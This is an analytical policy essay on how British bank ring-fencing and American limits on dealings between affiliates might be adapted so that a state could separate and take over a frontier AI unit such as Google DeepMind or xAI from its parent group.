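# Ring-fencing frontier AI units inside technology conglomerates

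## What it would take for a state to take over one AI unit

A ring-fence is a set of legal, financial and operational rules that keeps one company in a group able to run without the rest, while the group still owns it. In the best-known example, Britain requires its largest banks to keep their retail business in a separate company from their investment bank. Ring-fencing is relevant to AI because several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, also have substantial other businesses. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind as well as Google Search, YouTube and Android, and SpaceX owns xAI as well as a rocket business. A government that wanted control of the AI would have little use for the other businesses and good reasons not to disrupt them.

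A takeover here means that a state gains the power to direct a company, whether by owning it, appointing a trustee over it or voting its shares. It is the most extreme in a range of measures. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, predicts that Washington will move in stages, from mandatory reporting through conditions on release to classified joint work, and will consider outright nationalisation only if those stages fall short or there is a crisis. Part of the reason is that the leading labs have ties to cloud contracts, chip purchases and consumer platforms, so a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could answer quickly. A ring-fence would be intended to settle some of these questions in advance by defining what belongs to the AI unit.

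### Companies and departments

Company law treats a company as a person distinct from its owners, so the company can hold property, sign contracts, employ people and owe money in its own name. Lawyers call this principle separate legal personality, and the House of Lords confirmed it for English law in *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. When one company owns another, the owner is the parent and the other is its subsidiary. Companies under the same ultimate owner are affiliates. The parent can appoint and dismiss the subsidiary's directors, but the subsidiary itself owns its buildings and patents and owes its debts.

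A subsidiary is easier for a state to take over than a department. Whoever acquires a subsidiary's shares controls everything it holds, and its contracts continue unless a clause lets the other party leave on a change of control. A department has no shares, assets or contracts of its own. To take one over, a state would have to list the machines, files, patents, contracts and people it wanted, find out which company in the group holds each, and transfer them one by one.

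Legal separation, in which the unit's business sits in a company of its own, is not enough, because that company may still lack financial and operational separation. Financial separation means that the company has its own capital and cash and could pay its bills if the group stopped supporting it. Operational separation means that it has the staff, premises and systems to do its work, or contracts for them that survive a change of owner.

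### The AI units as they stand

Google DeepMind is the name of an operating unit, but there is also a British company called DeepMind Technologies Limited. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists it as an active private company incorporated in September 2010. Its only share has a nominal value of £0.0001 and belongs to DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company. Alphabet, an American corporation, is at the top of the ownership chain. On paper, a state could take over DeepMind Technologies Limited by taking that one share, and the British state could do so under its own law.

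A state that took the share would gain little with it. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company had revenue of £1,325 million, all from other Alphabet companies that paid it for research and development. Those affiliates also employ its whole workforce and charged it about £1,012 million for staff that year. Its tangible assets came to £176,000, all furniture and fixtures; the little computing equipment it owned was fully depreciated. Its cash goes into a pool that the group runs, and money owed by affiliates made up two-thirds of its £687 million in assets. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has promised in writing to support it financially for at least twelve months. After a hostile takeover, the company would depend entirely on the group it had just left for revenue, staff and financial backing.

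The energy figures support the same conclusion. The company reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, including heating, an average of under one megawatt. That is enough to run some offices, but a large training cluster draws a hundred megawatts or more, so Google's models must be trained on machines outside this company. It is harder to tell who owns the resulting models. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. DeepMind records its research spending as an expense when it is incurred, so the weights would not appear on its balance sheet even if it owned them.

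Controlling the company's board does not give control of the research. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, was not one of the company's two directors. Although the unit changed when Alphabet combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in 2023, the directors reported no impact on the company's operations. The unit has since moved closer to the parent's management. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had taken over daily operations as a senior vice president under Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, while Hassabis became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

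Alphabet's reporting treats frontier research as a central function, not a business. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, puts the costs of developing frontier models under "Alphabet-level activities", outside the segments that hold Google's products and its cloud business. That line also covers other things, so it doesn't show the unit's costs, but it suggests that the rest of the group funds the unit. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* reports that these activities lost $16.8 billion in 2025. The group as a whole made an operating profit of $129 billion. The group also depends on the unit, because all 15 of the group's products with at least half a billion users rely on Gemini models, and the same data centres serve those products and the researchers.

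xAI has a more distinct legal identity, though a less convenient one. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a document for its planned share listing, SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. with effect from 2 February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled both. The business became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and in October Musk announced a further change to SpaceXSI, which Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, traced to President Trump's preference for the term "Super Intelligence". The old name is still the clearest.

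A state could in principle take over the xAI holding company without taking SpaceX's rocket business. But xAI had bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and Musk said then that the two companies' futures were "intertwined" (Fortune, 2026). Unless SpaceX has rearranged its subsidiaries since, the holding company owns both the AI laboratory and a platform for political speech. For a democratic government, unintentionally seizing that platform would probably be worse than unintentionally seizing a rocket factory.

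xAI's finances would not stand alone either. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The investor Tunguz, summarising SpaceX's filing, put the AI segment's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion and its operating margin at minus 199 per cent. That implies a loss of some $6.4 billion, more than the roughly $4.4 billion that Starlink, the group's satellite internet service, earned. The segment also accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending. These numbers mix the laboratory with X's advertising and subscriptions, which is itself a sign of how little financial separation there is.

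A state would find it even harder to take over an AI unit at Meta, Microsoft or Alibaba because, as far as public descriptions show, none of these units is a company whose shares it could acquire. Meta Superintelligence Labs and Microsoft AI are divisions, and Alibaba developed its Qwen models inside its cloud-computing business. Subsidiaries in each group must hold the patents, leases and employment contracts, but the division names do not show which ones. This may matter less in Alibaba's case, because Beijing can already steer private firms through procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing, as The Cairo Review essay points out. A seizure that drove away the best engineers could also leave Beijing with a weaker laboratory than before.

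Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company with other businesses, such as search or rockets, to protect. Both were still privately held in July 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026), and Anthropic has since filed to go public. A state that took over either would acquire an AI company and little else. It would still face some of the same practical problems, because both companies depend on outside suppliers for computing, but they already have contracts with those suppliers. Inside a conglomerate, the equivalent arrangement may be no more than a manager's decision about who gets which machines.

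### Four ties and a test

Computing, data, intellectual property and staff tie an AI unit to its parent. Computing is the most visible tie, because the unit trains and runs its models in data centres that also serve the group's products. Some of the unit's data comes from those products, whose users agreed to deal with the parent, not a government. Intellectual property, including weights, code and patents, may be spread across affiliates, and the parent's products need it. The staff, who know how to build the next model, can resign.

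A state takeover of one AI unit works only if the unit can, without the parent's consent, run and secure its models, keep training new ones, and retain its staff. The parent's other businesses must also survive.

A unit could meet the consent condition without owning every machine it uses. It could rent computing from the parent, provided the parent has no right to switch that computing off and no practical means of doing so unnoticed. A state with the weights and a moderate number of chips could keep an existing model in service for some time, but training its successor takes far more computing and people who know how to do it. A state that could run a model but could not stop others from copying it would not control the system.

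If the state took over DeepMind Technologies as it stands, it would hold a company with no staff of its own, no significant computers and no outside customers, which would do little to keep the unit working. Alphabet could probably carry on with the people and machines that had never belonged to that company. If the state instead took everything the unit really uses, the laboratory might function, but products with billions of users would lose models and computing that they rely on. To be worth building, a ring-fence has to do better than either option at keeping both the unit and its parent working.

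### From failing banks to healthy groups

Bank ring-fencing protects a unit from the failure of its group, so the model does not transfer directly to an AI ring-fence meant to let a state remove a healthy unit from a healthy group.

A bank regulator steps in when a bank is failing or close to it, and can cite its capital and cash as evidence. A state that wanted to take over an AI unit would act on a judgement about security or public danger, which the company might dispute and the public might never see in full. Cancelling a failed bank's shares also destroys little value, because they are worth little or nothing, whereas the owners of a profitable conglomerate would be giving up something very valuable and would expect payment.

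The parent would also be in a different position from a collapsing bank, which may be unable to go on supplying computer systems or staff to its retail arm. Much of the preparation in banking deals with that danger. Alphabet would be able to go on supplying DeepMind but might not want to. In one respect this is an easier problem, because a court can order a solvent company to honour a contract, while an insolvent one may not have the money to comply. But a solvent parent also has time, good lawyers and, until the day of the takeover, control over where the unit keeps its weights and who employs its researchers. It would have a motive to make the ring-fence weak, because it would know that every improvement made the unit easier to take over.

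Even in banking, plans and powers prepared for a crisis may go unused. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required large financial institutions to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure, and gave a federal agency the power to take over such institutions. Zhang (2026) observes that hardly anyone seemed to bother with either in the panic of March 2023, which began with a run on Silicon Valley Bank. According to Zhang, they were designed for trouble at a single institution, but the 2023 crisis was a general panic. An AI ring-fence modelled on bank rules would be even further removed from the situation those rules were designed for.

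The nearest published scheme, like the rules for failing banks, applies only to insolvent firms. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes a federal agency that could seize a failing AI developer, remove its managers, freeze its weights so that nobody could delete or sell them, and turn it into a public research institute. Its hypothetical examples are OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of its provisions would be useful in any takeover, especially the duty on important firms to keep technical documentation and lodge code with a third party. But its defence against the charge of expropriation is that the shareholders have already lost everything, which would not apply to Alphabet because it is solvent. The proposal also does not require an AI unit to be separated from the other businesses of a solvent group.

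Other proposals also target the whole company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) is about two firms that are not part of a conglomerate. The R Street Institute, which opposes such ideas, describes Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of each large AI company. At Alphabet, that stake would also include half of the search business. R Street also describes reports of preliminary talks between federal officials and AI developers about public shareholdings.

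Research on government-led AI projects comes closer to the problem but doesn't resolve it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses the dangers of concentrating advanced AI development in one project, and acknowledges that a government could take control without literal nationalisation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, among its questions for future research, which legal and institutional routes an American national project could use to bring in other developers. There appears to be no published proposal to ring-fence a healthy AI unit so that a state could separate it from its group and take it over. The case for doing so has to combine the reasons given in AI policy with working examples of ring-fencing from banking law.

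## The case for a British-style ring-fence around the AI unit

Britain's ring-fence is the most complete working example in banking law. It makes a banking group prepare one of its businesses to run without the others, long before anyone needs to separate it, and lets the group keep owning it until then. The main argument for treating an AI unit the same way is that nobody can improvise a separation during an emergency.

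In 2008 the British government rescued entire banking groups because it could not let their everyday services stop and had no quick way to detach them. In 2010 it set up the Independent Commission on Banking, under the economist Sir John Vickers, to propose reforms. The commission's *Final Report* (2011) states that dealing with a failed bank generally means separating its functions, and that the authorities would probably be unable to do this after the failure unless the bank had already made them separable. A government that wanted to detach Google DeepMind from Alphabet quickly would be in much the same position, because working out which Alphabet companies hold what the laboratory uses would take longer than a crisis is likely to allow.

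### Why Vickers stopped short of a break-up

The Commission recommended that large British banks move the deposits and overdrafts of households and small businesses into a separate subsidiary. It chose these services because the economy cannot do without them even briefly and their customers have no ready alternative. Trading in securities, most derivatives and most business with other financial firms would have to stay outside the subsidiary. Lending to large companies could go on either side. The Commission estimated that between a sixth and a third of the British banks' £6 trillion in assets would fall inside.

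The most useful part of the report for AI is its test of whether a separation is good enough. The authorities should be confident that they can isolate the ring-fenced bank from its group "in a matter of days" and keep its services going without covering its losses. The group therefore has to guarantee the bank continuous access to the operations, staff, data and services it needs. These, together with intellectual property, are most of the ties between an AI unit and its parent.

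Some respondents to the Independent Commission on Banking's interim report wanted full separation, so that no company could own both a retail bank and an investment bank. They argued that customers would lose confidence in a retail bank if its sister bank collapsed, whatever the rules, and that managers with a common owner would always look for ways round the ring-fence. The Commission accepted that damage to one bank's reputation spreads within a group, but replied that this also gives the group a reason to rescue a struggling retail bank, and that a break-up would remove that support. Common ownership also had commercial value, because a group could move surplus capital to wherever it was short. Analysts' average estimates put this value at up to £4 billion a year, although the Commission thought the evidence mixed. EU law, which then applied in Britain, would also have made it hard to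 stop a European bank with an investment arm from buying a British retail bank.

A parent's support matters more to an AI unit than to a retail bank. A retail bank normally makes a profit and needs its parent's support only in bad years, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind appear to need their parents' money every year. A ring-fence would leave that funding in place until a takeover.

Barclays suggested to the Commission that putting a group's computer systems and other infrastructure into a separate service company would make the rest of the ring-fence unnecessary. The Commission considered that step necessary but not sufficient, because the loans and debts of both businesses would still be mixed on one balance sheet. An AI unit has far fewer financial assets to disentangle, so Barclays' argument is stronger for AI than it was for banking. A well-designed service company might achieve much of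 what a full ring-fence would.

One of the Commission's precedents was Wessex Water, a regulated English utility that belonged to the American energy company Enron and survived Enron's collapse in 2001. The Commission cited evidence that the independence of Wessex's board was crucial to the utility's survival. The case resembles the takeover of an AI unit more closely than most bank failures do, since a healthy company left its group intact. But Enron was bankrupt and in no position to resist the separation.

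### How the bank ring-fence works

Parliament enacted the ring-fence in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. According to HM Treasury's *Ring-fencing reforms* (2022), the banks had six years to comply.

The regime originally applied to banks with more than £25 billion in core deposits, broadly those of individuals and small businesses. Banks calculate the figure every quarter and average it over three years, so a brief surge does not bring a bank within the rules. In February 2025 the government raised the threshold to £35 billion. It also exempted retail-focused banks whose trading assets are below 10 per cent of their main capital, because they have little to separate. The exemption does not cover banks that belong to a globally important group. The five groups that now have ring-fenced banks are Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and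 Santander, according to HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026).

The law sorts these groups' business into three kinds. Core activities, mainly taking deposits from households and small businesses, must be inside the ring-fenced bank. Excluded activities, such as dealing in investments on the bank's own account and trading commodities, must be outside it. The ring-fenced bank also may not lend to most other financial institutions, and until February 2025 it could not open a branch or subsidiary outside the European Economic Area. Most other business, including mortgages, company loans and payment services, can go on either side. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), a statutory review chaired by Keith Skeoch, describes how the groups have used this freedom differently. Barclays, with a large international business, built a comparatively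 small ring-fenced bank, while Lloyds and NatWest put most of their business inside theirs.

The ring-fenced bank has its own board, and the chair and at least half of the other directors must be independent. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, still expects the board to follow the parent's instructions as any subsidiary's board would, and to refuse only those that would breach the ring-fencing rules. Directors have good reason to refuse those, because the bank could lose its authorisation if it broke the rules. The regulator can also force a group that undermines the ring-fence to split up, a threat known as "electrification".

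The bank must meet its requirements for capital and ready cash without counting the group's resources. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The bank can pay dividends to its parent only if it would still meet those requirements. It must deal with the rest of the group on arm's-length terms, those that unrelated companies would agree, so that the parent cannot sell it poor assets at high prices or borrow from it cheaply. The Independent Commission on Banking also wanted to cap the bank's unsecured exposure to the rest of its group at a quarter of the bank's capital, the same limit as for any outside borrower.

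The rules on shared services matter most for AI. Under rule 9.1 in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026), a ring-fenced bank that regularly needs a service or facility from its own group can take it only from a "permitted supplier", which is either a company inside the ring-fence or a group company whose only business is to provide services or facilities to others. The regulator's examples of services include data processing, information technology and data centres, so the group's investment bank cannot run the retail bank's computers. The rule makes an exception for access to payment and clearing systems, and the bank can still hire a supplier from outside the group.

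Under Rule 9.2, if the bank needs a service for its core activities, the contract must not let anyone end, suspend or materially change it because of what another group company has done or failed to do, or because that company's finances have worsened. Under Rule 9.3, if one permitted supplier depends on a second that gets into financial trouble, the first supplier can cut back whatever it can't deliver, provided that the bank has taken all reasonable steps to limit the damage and the first supplier uses its best efforts to do the same.

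In July 2026 the PRA proposed deleting all three rules, arguing that newer operational continuity rules give enough protection. The consultation closed on 14 October, according to Wiles in *PRA proposes removing 'shared services' rules for ring-fenced bodies*.

### Dividing a business that already exists

A law requiring a bank to split does not itself transfer the bank's accounts or contracts. Barclays had millions of customers under contract with a single company, and moving them one by one would have required each customer's consent.

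Parliament solved this by adding ring-fencing transfer schemes to Part VII of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The bank draws up a scheme listing the accounts, loans, property and contracts to be moved. An independent expert approved by the regulator reports on whether the scheme would harm anyone and, if so, whether the harm is greater than the purpose of the ring-fence reasonably requires. Anyone who expects to be harmed can object before the High Court, which decides whether to approve the scheme. If it does, its order transfers everything together. Barclays used such a scheme in 2018 to transfer its British retail business to a new company, Barclays Bank UK.

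An AI unit would need a similar procedure for transferring property and contracts, because its parent probably signed many of its agreements with chip makers, power companies and publishers on behalf of the whole group. Some contracts would have to be divided so that both the unit and the rest of the group could keep using them. Parliament would have to pass new legislation, since the existing procedure was written for banks. Even then, an English court might not be able to transfer American property or contracts governed by American law, and Alphabet holds much of what DeepMind uses through American companies.

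A further problem is that model weights can be copied. When a loan moves to a new company, the old company no longer has it. A court could transfer ownership of a set of weights in the same way, but any copies on the parent's machines would still work.

### What the ring-fence has achieved and cost

The Skeoch review found that British retail banking was safer than before the financial crisis, partly because of ring-fencing. Each large retail business now had its own capital and cash, and regulators could supervise it more easily. The panel found no evidence that banks were "tunnelling under" the ring-fence. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that a reluctant parent company would evade the rules, although a powerful regulator was already watching these banks closely.

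The panel was much less positive about the ring-fence as a way to separate the retail bank from its group. It thought this would help only in "some very narrow scenarios", such as a failure that began in the investment bank. The original idea was to save the retail bank and let the rest of the group become insolvent, but the Bank of England told the panel that this was unlikely to be a credible option because the rest also performs functions that the economy needs. The panel credited progress towards ending bailouts to newer powers for restructuring a whole failing group. It advised keeping the ring-fence for now but expected its benefits to diminish. No ring-fenced bank has failed since 2019, so nobody has yet had to separate one from its group in an emergency.

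This objection is weaker when the unit and its group are both healthy. A government that took over DeepMind would only have to make sure that Google Search could still use the models it relies on, without having to choose between rescuing Search and letting it fail.

Ring-fencing has also changed what banks do. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, by the Bank of England economists Chavaz and Elliott (2020), treats the reform as a natural experiment. Banks usually choose their own structure, which makes it hard to tell whether structure affects lending or the reverse, but here the law imposed the change. In an article that Finadium reposted, the economists reported that the share funded by retail deposits rose by about 18 percentage points after the reform for assets that can sit inside the ring-fence, such as mortgages, and fell by about 45 points for those outside.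 Deposits are a cheap source of money, so the affected banks turned towards mortgages, which became cheaper for households. They also cut back on credit lines to companies and on underwriting new securities.

The Skeoch panel considered ring-fencing's effect on mortgage pricing minor at most, citing research that attributed about a tenth of the fall in mortgage margins between 2013 and 2019 to ring-fencing. Even so, the working paper gives reason to expect side effects from an AI ring-fence. Computing power and money reserved for the unit would stay in frontier research even when YouTube or the cloud business could use them more profitably. A parent that had lost free access to the unit's work might also start building models elsewhere.

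Bardoscia and Pang (2023), in *Ring-fencing in financial networks*, modelled how losses spread between banks and found that ring-fenced banks were insulated because they could not lend to other financial institutions. Central Banking's *Ring-fencing protects retail banks, but lowers total equity value* reports that ring-fencing also concentrates riskier assets in the other banks and makes the banking system as a whole worth less.

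The direct costs have been moderate. In 2013 the Treasury expected operating costs of £400 million to £1.2 billion a year across the industry, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Banks reported £0.5 billion to the Skeoch review for 2022, near the bottom of that range. They also reported £1 billion a year for lost business, extra capital and similar items, and £2.9 billion in one-off costs. The panel treated all these figures as indicative because many were hard to measure. The PRA attributes only 5 to 10 per cent of the operating costs to the shared-services rules.

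Seven groups were subject to the regime in 2022, so the one-off cost averaged about £410 million each. Alphabet makes that much operating profit in less than two days. A ring-fence around DeepMind could cost far more, because a data centre is more expensive to duplicate than a payroll system. Even so, cost alone is unlikely to be the deciding objection for a company of Alphabet's size.

The government is now loosening the bank ring-fence while keeping its main structure. In May 2026 HM Treasury rejected a proposal from some banks to let funding move more freely between the two sides of the ring-fence, because the two sides would then depend more on each other. But it supported giving ring-fenced banks an allowance for business that the rules otherwise bar. In a July consultation paper, it proposed capping this business at 10 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk (its loans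 and similar assets, adjusted for the chance of loss). Banks would average the figures over 36 months and disclose how they were using the allowance. The Treasury thinks this could make up to £80 billion in financing available, and it plans to put the final regulations before Parliament in 2027.

Ministers also want to move much of the detail out of legislation and into the regulator's rulebook, where it is easier to change. The Skeoch panel found the regime too rigid. In one case, a small firm could not open even a basic savings account because the law classed it as a financial institution. Any AI ring-fence would need the same flexibility from the start.

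### Translating the rules to an AI unit

A threshold for AI would need two parts, one for frontier capability and one for the size of the group's other businesses. The second part could follow the exemption for banks that do little trading. OpenAI and Anthropic would be exempt because neither has much other business to separate from its laboratory.

Frontier capability is much harder to measure. A bank's ledger records exactly how much it owes each depositor, but research has no comparable unit. The usual substitute is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a parent company could try to stay below it. German banks did this with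 their country's ring-fencing law, which applies above certain levels of trading assets. The Skeoch review reports that they stayed below those levels or gave up the business, and that no German bank has ever had to ring-fence anything. A regulator could instead designate AI groups by name, with a right of appeal. Companies would find this less predictable but harder to avoid.

The three-year average would not work at all. xAI was founded in 2023 and had a competitive frontier model within two years.

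Vickers chose core activities by asking which services had to continue. For a takeover, the better question is what the state must control. That would include training frontier models, storing their weights and training code, testing them for dangerous abilities and running them for essential users. As with retail deposits, the law would have to bar the rest of the group from these activities. Otherwise the parent could open a second laboratory outside the ring-fence. This is a realistic possibility, since Alphabet owned both DeepMind and Google Brain for nine years before combining them.

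Search, advertising, YouTube and rockets would be excluded activities, as would running X, which xAI's holding company may still own. They would be excluded so that a government could not acquire them along with the laboratory. In banking, trading is excluded because its losses could bring down the retail bank, but YouTube poses no such danger to DeepMind. Smaller models, scientific applications and sales to outside customers could go on either side, as loans to companies can in banking.

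The line between research and products would keep moving. A team that adapts a Gemini model for Search is working with frontier weights, and it may discover something that improves the next model. A regulator could classify such work by the computing power or weights it uses, but the right classification might change within months. The Treasury's 10 per cent allowance is worth copying. If the unit could spend a tenth of its computing on product work, and affiliates could do a limited amount of model development, the regulator would have fewer borderline cases to decide.

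The unit's board would have an independent chair and independent directors in at least half of the other seats. They would need to understand AI and security, and some would probably need security clearance. Finding enough qualified people without ties to the industry would be difficult. The board would normally follow Alphabet's strategy, but it would refuse an instruction to move the weights to another affiliate. A bank's directors can refuse with some confidence because the bank cannot operate without the regulator's authorisation. An AI laboratory needs no comparable licence to do research, so the law would have to create a penalty that the parent took equally seriously.

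A regulator would learn little about an AI unit from a bank-style capital ratio, because the unit's most valuable assets are its weights and its staff's knowledge. The unit would need enough cash and prepaid computing to keep working while the state and the parent argued. For DeepMind Technologies, a year's reserve would exceed £1 billion for staff alone. The company would also exceed the Commission's limit on dealings with the group, which is a quarter of capital. Affiliates owe it money equal to two-thirds of its assets, and since its capital cannot exceed its assets, that is at least two and a half times the limit.

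The requirement to trade on arm's-length terms would transfer more easily. Google already sells computing and access to Gemini models to outsiders, so market prices exist for much of what the unit would buy from its parent or sell to it. There is no market price for Google users' private data, or for a model that the company considers too dangerous to release.

Rule 9.1 also fits well. Alphabet could put its data centres, networks and security staff into a service company that supplied both DeepMind and Search, so that neither depended on the other's managers for machines. Rule 9.2 would need rewriting, because it stops a supplier from withdrawing over trouble elsewhere in the group, whereas after a takeover the supplier would want to withdraw because the state controlled its customer. The new rule would have to forbid that, along with less obvious obstruction such as slow repairs or low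 priority for new chips.

Until 2025, Britain barred ring-fenced banks from having branches outside the European Economic Area, because foreign operations could make a failing bank harder to deal with. Similar reasoning applies to an AI unit, since a state can be sure of controlling only the parts on its own territory. Britain would need DeepMind's weights, a large enough data centre and most of the key researchers to be in the country. The United States would have less difficulty with Alphabet or SpaceX, because both parents are American companies.

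The British timetable may be the hardest part to copy. British banks had about six years to prepare, and a bank that grows past the threshold today gets four. Six years ago OpenAI's most capable language model was GPT-3, which could not reliably multiply two three-digit numbers. A ring-fence designed around today's laboratories and completed in 2032 could easily enclose the wrong machines, or even the wrong company. A government that wanted one would do better to start with steps a group can take in months: creating a separate company, listing everything the unit uses, appointing the board and signing supply contracts that the parent cannot cancel. The group could divide the data centres later.

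## The case for American-style limits on dealings between parent and subsidiary

American banking law interferes less with a group's structure than Britain's ring-fence does, because it leaves the bank in place and limits what it can do for its affiliates. Applied to AI, this approach would let DeepMind's researchers keep working beside Google's product teams while a regulator limited the money, machines and models that passed between them. The regulator could start with today's companies instead of waiting years for a reorganisation. The risk is that the AI unit would obey every limit and still be unable to operate without its parent.

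### Sections 23A and 23B

Congress enacted section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act in 1933, after banks had made preferential loans to affiliates that speculated in securities. *From Gramm-Leach-Bliley to Dodd-Frank* (Omarova, 2011) recounts that Congress thought a complete ban on affiliates impractical and limited the loans instead. A separate part of the same reform, the Glass-Steagall Act, kept banks and securities firms apart. In 1987 Congress added section 23B, which requires banks to deal with their affiliates on market terms. When Congress let banks and securities firms share an owner again in 1999, supporters of the change argued that the two sections would keep the banks safe.

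The Federal Reserve issued the detailed rules in 2002 as Regulation W. According to the notice that introduced it, *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates* (2002), the sections are meant to limit both the risk that affiliates pose to a bank and the bank's ability to pass its federal subsidy on to them. The subsidy comes from deposit insurance and access to central-bank loans, which let a bank borrow more cheaply than other firms.

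Section 23A limits "covered transactions", in which a bank could lose money because of an affiliate, such as lending to the affiliate, buying its securities or assets, or guaranteeing its debts. The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* reproduces the statute, which caps these transactions at 10 per cent of the bank's "capital stock and surplus" for any one affiliate and 20 per cent for all affiliates together. Capital stock and surplus is roughly the bank's regulatory capital plus its reserves against bad loans.

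A bank with $50 billion of capital and surplus could therefore have $5 billion of covered transactions with one affiliate and $10 billion with all of them. If it had already lent $4 billion to its group's securities firm, it could lend that firm another $1 billion, which would leave $5 billion for the rest of the group. A $3 billion credit line to the group's insurance company would then count in full even if the insurer drew only $1 billion, because the bank would have to provide the rest on request. The bank also could not avoid the limits by lending to an outside customer who passed the money on. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (2002) treats any part of such a loan that reaches an affiliate as a loan to that affiliate.

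The affiliate must also put up collateral. For that further $1 billion, the securities firm could pledge $1.1 billion in state bonds, $1.2 billion in corporate debt or $1.3 billion in shares or property. If it pledged $1 billion in US government bonds, the loan would not count towards the limits. It could not pledge its own shares or debt, because they would lose their value just when the bank needed them.

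The bank may not buy a "low-quality asset" from an affiliate, such as a loan on which payments are more than 30 days late. The only general exception is for an asset the bank had committed to buy, after its own credit check, before the affiliate acquired it. Without this ban, a group could move its bad loans into the bank and leave the deposit insurer to cover the losses.

Section 23B covers a wider range of dealings, including sales of assets to affiliates and payments for services. Like the British arm's-length rules, it ties their terms to those of the market. The terms must be at least as favourable to the bank as those of comparable deals with outsiders or, if there are none, terms the bank would in good faith offer an outsider.

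### Fair prices do not prevent dependence

Suppose the same $50 billion bank pays an affiliate $2 billion a year to run all its computers. Buying a service is not a covered transaction, so the 10 per cent limit and the collateral rules do not apply. Section 23B applies only to the terms, so the bank complies if the affiliate charges what an outside supplier would. Yet the bank could not open its branches if the affiliate stopped work. Other American rules, on outsourcing and on planning for a bank's failure, deal with that danger.

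An AI unit that rents computing from its parent would be in the same position. Alphabet could supply every chip that DeepMind uses without breaching a copy of section 23B, as long as the price was fair. It could even supply them free, because the rule only bars terms that disadvantage the bank. A gift from its parent makes a bank safer, but an AI unit that gets its computing free has no supply contract to rely on after a takeover and no budget to replace the computing it loses.

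DeepMind Technologies would breach both the 20 per cent limit and the British cap on dealings with the group. It could comply by moving most of its money from the group's cash pool to an outside bank. It would still depend on its affiliates for staff and computing, but that dependence would not count towards any limit.

An AI version of section 23A would therefore have to measure what the unit receives as well as what it gives. A regulator could cap the share of the unit's computing that affiliates supply under contracts they can cancel at will. The cap would exempt machines that the unit owned, or rented under a contract the parent could not cancel, much as section 23A exempts banks' loans backed by government bonds. The ban on low-quality assets would also be useful, because a parent that expected a takeover might sell the unit its ageing chips, or transfer unprofitable leases and lawsuits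 to it.

Percentage limits would not work for model weights, because an affiliate that receives one copy has the whole model. The regulator would have to approve each transfer or prohibit them all. If all of a group's products ran on the unit's models, the regulator would receive so many requests that it would probably approve most of them by category, and those categories would then matter more than the limit itself.

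### When the Federal Reserve lifted the limits

The Federal Reserve can exempt a transaction from section 23A if it finds the exemption to be in the public interest and consistent with the section's purposes. Omarova studied the exemption letters the Fed published between 1996 and 2010 and found that it granted exemptions on a huge scale during the financial crisis.

On 20 August 2007, as investors fled from mortgage securities, the Federal Reserve allowed the main banks of Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase to provide up to $25 billion each to their securities affiliates. The affiliates were to pass the money on to investors who could no longer borrow against such securities. The $25 billion was at most a little under 30 per cent of a bank's capital, compared with a statutory limit of 10 per cent for dealings with one affiliate. Similar exemptions for Deutsche Bank, Barclays and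 Royal Bank of Scotland brought the total allowed to $118 billion by mid-October, though the banks may have used less.

The Federal Reserve attached conditions, such as requiring more than full collateral and revaluing it daily. Omarova doubts that these protected the banks much, since the collateral consisted of securities that hardly anyone wanted to buy.

Later exemptions went further from the section's purpose. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve let Wachovia's bank buy up to $7 billion of illiquid debt from the group's securities firms. The firms had agreed to take the debt back from customers to settle charges of misleading them about its risk. The same month the Federal Reserve let the bank owned by GMAC, the car-finance company tied to General Motors, lend beyond the limit to people buying GM cars. In May 2009 it extended the exemption to loans for dealers' inventory, without setting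 an end date. It also stopped requiring collateral for GMAC's promise to cover the bank's losses, because the Treasury was putting money into GMAC. According to Omarova, the Federal Reserve had never before let a bank pass its federal subsidy to an industrial affiliate.

Omarova accepts that the Federal Reserve may have had little choice, because the collapse of those markets would have hurt the banks too. She objects to treating section 23A as the main protection for banks when regulators will always suspend it in a severe crisis. She also considers the argument that exemptions were rare compared with the volume of dealings between affiliates, so the section may work well in ordinary times. The published letters are not enough to test this, because the Federal Reserve does not publish its refusals and banks usually drop a request when officials seem reluctant. A later law-review article,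 *Who's Looking Out for the Banks*, concludes that critics of the 1999 reform appear to have been right to fear what would happen once banks joined larger financial groups.

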